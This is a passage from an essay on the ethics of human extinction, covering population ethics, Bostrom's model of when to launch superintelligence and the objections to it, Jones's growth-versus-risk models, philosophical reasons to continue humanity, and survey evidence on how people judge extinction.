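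Using 10^24 here is a problem because estimates that large describe how many people space could support. If our descendants eventually fill it, an extra person today makes the population reach its limit slightly sooner but hardly changes the total. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that futures in which resources limit the population may matter most, even if they are unlikely, because they contain the most people. In those futures, preventing extinction does far more good than preventing a disaster from which humanity recovers. Increasing the available resources would also have a lasting effect, but probably a small one. Each year's delay in settling other galaxies puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, so avoiding it is worth about as much as a one-in-5-billion cut in extinction risk.

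The model also assumes that policymakers already divide their budget well. Shulman and Thornley think governments badly neglect global catastrophes. If governments neglect the worst catastrophes most, cheap ways to prevent extinction remain, and a donor can do more good by funding them than the ratio implies.

### Gambling with the lives of people now alive

All the arguments so far treat extinction as a risk to reduce. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much of that risk present people should accept in return for a large benefit to themselves. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a radical advance in medicine.

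He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If building it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

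These figures compare building superintelligence immediately with never building it. In practice people could wait while researchers made it safer, but about 2.5% of those now alive would die in each year of waiting. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, it is best not to wait. The formula gives these delays:

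| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting usually gains too little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast, so the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. The risk remaining at launch can still be very high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch once it reaches about 19%, because another year of safety work would then save no more people alive today than would die of ordinary causes during that year.

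If people care 3% less about each successive year of their lives, the extra centuries count for much less, and the break-even risk for launching immediately falls from 97% to 44%. If life after launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%. When the improvement in quality is large enough, this discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less the more years they have, and for them longer delays are best.

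He thinks safety work would go fastest once the system existed and researchers could test it. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. People who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the delay. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would lengthen the delay, since people would lose less by waiting.

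Bostrom calls this one of several ways to look at the question, leaves future generations for later work, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret military programmes.

### Objections to the gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and fears that people building AI will treat Bostrom's paper as a reason to hurry. He objects to the paper's likely influence, so the calculation could still be correct.

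Häggström's more fundamental objection is that present people care about more than how long and how well they live, and many of them want humanity to continue. Bostrom considers people's concern for their children and parents, and thinks the two roughly cancel out, but he leaves aside their concern for people not yet born. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, a policy meant to serve present people should not ignore what they want.

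Häggström points out that Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery but never mentions consent. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. The lack of consent seems the most serious weakness in the comparison, because a higher average life expectancy does not give one person the right to gamble with another's life.

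The calculation also treats death as the worst possible result. A superintelligence that could keep people alive for centuries could also make those centuries miserable. If a launch had a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the break-even risk of death would fall from 97% to 77%.

### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Jones treats the problem as a trade-off between wealth and survival. In the simpler model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. The risk from an extra year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption,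 and they should stop using AI when the multiple reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of welfare, people should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate economists often use, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start in either case.

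A second model asks what single risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent benefit:

| Value of extra consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more consumption. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, justifies a larger risk because people can weigh the added years directly against the years they would lose through extinction. Bostrom's result is so high for the same reason, since he assumes 35 times as many years. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10%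 of people, although many would disagree.

### When later people count

Whether later people affect such decisions depends partly on discounting. At the 7% rate in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, saving 10 billion lives 500 years from now is worth far less than saving one life today. At 3%, it is worth about as much as saving 3,800 lives today. Utilitarians usually refuse to discount welfare just because it comes later, but they can allow for the chance that later people never exist.

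*The Paradox of Doom* distinguishes the risk of human extinction from the risk of one's own death. Suppose that each year a person has a 2.5% chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct. Someone who cares only about their own life should give a benefit 100 years away about 7% of its full weight, because they will probably be dead by then. Someone who cares as much about later members of their family line as about themselves should give it about 90%, because new members replace those who die and only extinction would end the line.

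In the running example, suppose that the 32 billion units people now alive would lose by dying early represent their remaining 40 years. At the same welfare per year, 1,400 years would be worth 1,120 billion. Without superintelligence, suppose that later people are either certain to exist or have a 10% chance of never existing, which superintelligence would remove if it did not kill everyone first. The highest risk of extinction worth taking would then be:

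| Who counts | Later people otherwise certain to exist | 10% chance they never exist |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 97% | 97% |
| Later people too | 12% | 21% |
| A hundred times as many later people | 0.1% | 10% |

On the total view, the benefit to present people matters less as the number of possible future lives grows. When that number is very large, the case for superintelligence depends almost entirely on whether it would remove more extinction risk than it would create. This assumes that future lives would be good on balance and that equally happy machines would not take our place.

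The total view also gives more reason to wait. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes in the meantime. For people now alive, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. For a total utilitarian who expects a vast future, it is after about 38 years, when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Many people now alive would die during those extra 29 years.

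Jones finds one case in which caring more about the future justifies taking a larger risk of extinction. If AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91% in the middle row of his table. His model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, which doubles the number alive and justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results require room for the extra people. They also assume that the choice is now or never, but a total utilitarian would lose very little by waiting a few decades.

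## Reasons to survive other than future welfare

Suppose everyone now alive freely decides to have no children, and the last of them grow old in comfort, content with their choice. On the total view, the loss would still be the running example's 8,000 billion units, while on the strict person-affecting view there would be no loss. Many people who reject the total view still feel that this peaceful ending would be a great loss, and some philosophers have tried to explain why without adding up the welfare of later people.

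### Humanity as something worth keeping

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something slightly better. Frick applies a similar idea to humanity, which he thinks is valuable in itself, like a natural wonder or a great work of art. On his view, we should respond to that value by sustaining humanity, even if adding one more happy person would not make the world better.

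Frick does not think the survival of the species would be enough. If each human generation started from scratch with no knowledge of the one before, he says, much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. Finneron-Burns objects that "humanity" then sounds like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. If the value belongs to such an entity, we may have some reason to prolong its history even when the people in it are miserable. Someone could reply that only a flourishing humanity is worth keeping. Later people's welfare would then be a condition of humanity's value, but that value would not be the sum of their welfare.

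On this view, there is a reason against the peaceful ending even if everyone agrees to it, because it would destroy something valuable. But the reason doesn't grow with the number of later people. A stable population of 100 million would keep humanity going as well as 10 billion would, and if enough people want children anyway, nobody else has to do anything. If too few did, the value of humanity might justify high taxes to support parents, but it is much harder to see how it could justify making anyone bear a child.

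The conservation argument also covers less of the future than the total view does. Mogensen points out that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by its physical and mental similarity to people today. That definition would exclude descendants who had changed radically, which in a million years could be all of them. The argument is therefore a strong objection to replacing humans with happy machines but gives little reason to care about the distant future.

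Frick wants this account to replace the appeal to future happy lives, so he also defends neutrality about adding people. He borrows an argument from Broome: when a government makes roads safer, the people it saves will have descendants whose combined welfare is far greater than their own, yet nobody counts those descendants when judging the measure. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nobody counts the descendants with bad lives either, although neutrality does not extend to them. They suggest that we ignore all these people because we know so little about how their lives will go. This reply weakens Frick's evidence. They also suggest that we do count future people when we set out to help them, for instance through genetic screening. This is less convincing, because screening affects how well future people live, or which people are born, rather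 than whether there are any, and someone who is neutral about adding people can still count those benefits.

### Work that needs successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) considers what the future means to people now alive. In *The Afterlife*, he asks you to imagine that you will live out your natural life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He also imagines that everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no new generation follows. He expects that many activities would then seem much less worthwhile. For example, a researcher whose work might cure a disease in fifty years would have little reason to continue.

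Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after our own deaths. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, describes Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" as the claim that many of our ways of valuing things presuppose that human life will continue. Scheffler suggests that we reasonably care more about the fate of unknown future people than about our own survival or that of our loved ones.

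Gray (2017), however, argues in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning could largely survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios. A meal with friends, for example, seems valuable whether or not a later generation exists. In a review of Scheffler's later work, Greaves suggests that wanting to be needed by future generations may be common but not healthy, and that people might do better to appreciate what is valuable in the present.

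Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, sets out four kinds of reason to care about later people:

- *Interest*: the value of many of our activities depends on humanity's survival.
- *Love*: many people love humanity and would be distressed to see it harmed or destroyed.
- *Valuation*: singing, friendship, jokes and much else that we value would disappear with us.
- *Reciprocity*: later people depend on us, and the value of our lives depends on them.

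Greaves argues that these reasons are less independent of utilitarianism than they seem. If people should protect the future because it makes their own lives more worthwhile, the reason is self-interested, and she finds it somewhat grotesque to dwell on this when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that he is then either reporting that people already care or relying on the fact that future people matter, as utilitarians already claim.

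Her argument works better against reasons of interest than against reasons of love. Parents have reasons to protect their own child that are more than a description of their feelings and do not come from adding up everyone's welfare. Attachment to humanity might give reasons in the same way. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, also thinks Scheffler should rely on our attachment to humanity rather than our contribution to its future.

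On the self-interested reading, the argument can justify asking people now alive to give up only as much as the future is worth to them. If knowing they were the last generation lowered the welfare of each of the 8 billion by one unit, the loss would be 8 billion units, a quarter of the loss from early deaths and a thousandth of the loss on the total view. That loss would mostly disappear if everyone were content with the peaceful ending. Reasons of love could justify a larger sacrifice, as parents often give up more for their children than they get back, but the amount would depend on how strongly people were attached to humanity.

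Humanity will not last forever, so some generation will be the last. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He also thinks that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between these two kinds of reasons.

### Finishing what earlier people began

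Jonathan Bennett did not think that the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them. He still felt it would be a shame if humanity ended with some of its long projects incomplete, but he regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops this preference into an argument that others could accept.

Knutzen distinguishes projects that can only continue from projects that can also make progress towards a goal. Art may be of the first kind. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can build on what earlier ones discovered. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. If humanity died out now, science would end before reaching its goal.

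This value is separate from welfare. Suppose that in one future, 1,000 billion people have an average welfare of 8 but make no further important discoveries, while in another, 900 billion people have the same average welfare and work out how all the physical forces fit together. On the total view, the first future is better by 800 billion units of welfare. Knutzen thinks we have some reason to choose the second because it would be more meaningful, but leaves open how strong that reason is.

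Knutzen considers the worry that progress without any gain in welfare is pointless, like people holding lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space when nobody will ever see it and nobody enjoys taking part. Knutzen replies that science is different because understanding nature is a worthwhile goal and people find meaning in working towards it. The second reason relies on what the work means to people, which brings the argument closer to Scheffler's.

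Only some unfinished goals count in favour of survival. Ending hunger is urgent while people exist, but an empty world contains no hungry people, so the goal gives us no reason to ensure that more people exist. If humanity completed science and every other project that does count, Knutzen's argument would give no reason to regret its extinction. On this argument, a peaceful ending this century would be regrettable because so much remains to be discovered. But the argument does not imply that it would be wrong, and Knutzen allows that welfare might almost always outweigh this consideration. If science could be finished in 10,000 years, the argument would give no reason to sacrifice anything for the billion years after that.

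Kaczmarek and Beard make a different argument about the past in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. They claim that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This is a more direct objection to the peaceful ending, because those people are dead and cannot consent to it.

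Knutzen doubts that such duties explain why extinction would be bad. Many people who made sacrifices wanted their children and grandchildren to live in freedom, and those descendants did. If later descendants freely decide to have no children, they have not obviously betrayed anyone. The duty is more plausible where people worked for a distant future, as some scientists and reformers have. Even then, it is hard to believe that past sacrifices, however great, could oblige people to have children they don't want. They might oblige people to make smaller sacrifices, such as paying to preserve knowledge or to prevent wars.

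### What we owe to people who never exist

Contractualists judge acts by whether we can justify them to each person they affect. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Only individuals' own reasons count, so nobody can reasonably reject a principle just because following it would leave less happiness in the world.

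Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early or causing them suffering and despair. If we never create someone, nobody exists to be burdened or to object, so the peaceful ending would wrong no one. On her view, we might still have to make large sacrifices to prevent a war or a pandemic, because each living person has a strong claim not to be killed, but we would not be making them for the sake of later lives.

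Beard and Kaczmarek think a contractualist could give possible people a claim to exist. One way would be to treat never existing as equivalent to a life at zero welfare, so that everyone we fail to create is worse off. They reject this approach because countless possible people would never be born whatever principles we followed. If each of them could object as strongly as a living person forced to live at zero welfare, almost every principle could be rejected.

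Beard and Kaczmarek prefer the idea, from Parfit's last paper, that a happy life can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. On this view, when we don't create a happy person, we impose no burden but fail to give a benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why contractualists should count only burdens. They also suspect that Finneron-Burns would accept that we can wrong people by giving them terrible lives, in which case she can't set aside every harm or benefit that comes with existence.

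The obvious reply, similar to Roberts's answer to McMahan, is that only the person with the terrible life exists to complain. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the happy person's reason belongs to the alternative outcome, where that person exists and is glad to. But a contractualist can insist that a complaint must come from someone in the outcome we choose, and Beard and Kaczmarek admit that nothing they say could force a contractualist who holds this view to abandon it.

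Even if they are right, we may not have to do much for possible people. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that the claims of people who exist anyway could take priority, which would keep nearly every principle from being open to rejection. Contractualists also usually compare individuals' objections one by one, so a trillion possible people would not have a claim a trillion times as strong as one person's. A woman's objection to an unwanted pregnancy would then outweigh the claim of any possible child. Possible people's claims might make the peaceful ending wrong if preventing it required only a minor inconvenience from each person, but not if it required a large sacrifice.

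### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a smaller difference between near-extinction and extinction than between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

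Each participant saw one of five versions:

- *Basic*: the three outcomes with no further information.
- *Zebras*: the catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of zebras.
- *Sterility*: the catastrophes leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but kill nobody.
- *Reminder*: the basic version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.
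- *Good future*: if humanity survives, it has a very long future with no war, crime or sadness, even after the smaller catastrophe.

The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The last two groups saw only the basic and good-future versions. The table shows the share who thought the loss of the last survivors was the greater difference:

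| Version | British | American | Students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct for the general public and students. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths, which are similar in both catastrophes, and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The sterility version supports this less clearly than the others, because the American result did not differ significantly from the result in the basic version.

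Telling people that the future would be long and good had the largest effect, but it isn't clear which part of the description mattered. People were told that the future would be happy, that humanity was certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone could give the same answer because they want to add happy lives or because they want to conserve a civilization.

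The percentages also leave out people who gave any other ranking, some of whom may not think extinction is the worst outcome. Among everyone who saw each version, the British share rises from 19% in the basic version to 67% in the good-future version.

Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), close to the midpoint of 4. Later experiments suggest that people are less neutral. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), the source of the experiments on average welfare described earlier, Caviola, Mogensen and two colleagues found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, and that a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. These judgements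 conflict with Narveson's slogan and give some support to weighting suffering more heavily than happiness.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good or bad. Between 66% and 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said good. American participants rated the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died as the strongest reasons why it would be bad. On average, people thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one but considered both bad. So people other than philosophers also care about progress, although the participants were rating reasons that the researchers had listed.

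The priority people give to preventing extinction depends largely on how researchers ask. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, some participants first said how likely a disaster that would kill a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then gave a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction instead of 20%, but gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other issues. A short course in expected value did not raise its priority either.

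Schubert (2019), in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describes people's judgements about extinction as relatively unstable, probably in part because few have thought much about the question. They are therefore weak evidence about how bad extinction would be. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to think extinction uniquely bad, but reflective people can still be wrong. The risk reducers may have thought more about the question, or they may have chosen their cause because they already agreed with Parfit.

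Surveys are better evidence of what people care about. Researchers could use them to test Scheffler's conjecture by asking people how their plans would change if they knew no generations would follow. Surveys can also help a government that wants to respect its citizens' concern for posterity, but answers to a single question are a poor guide to how much those citizens would be willing to give up.
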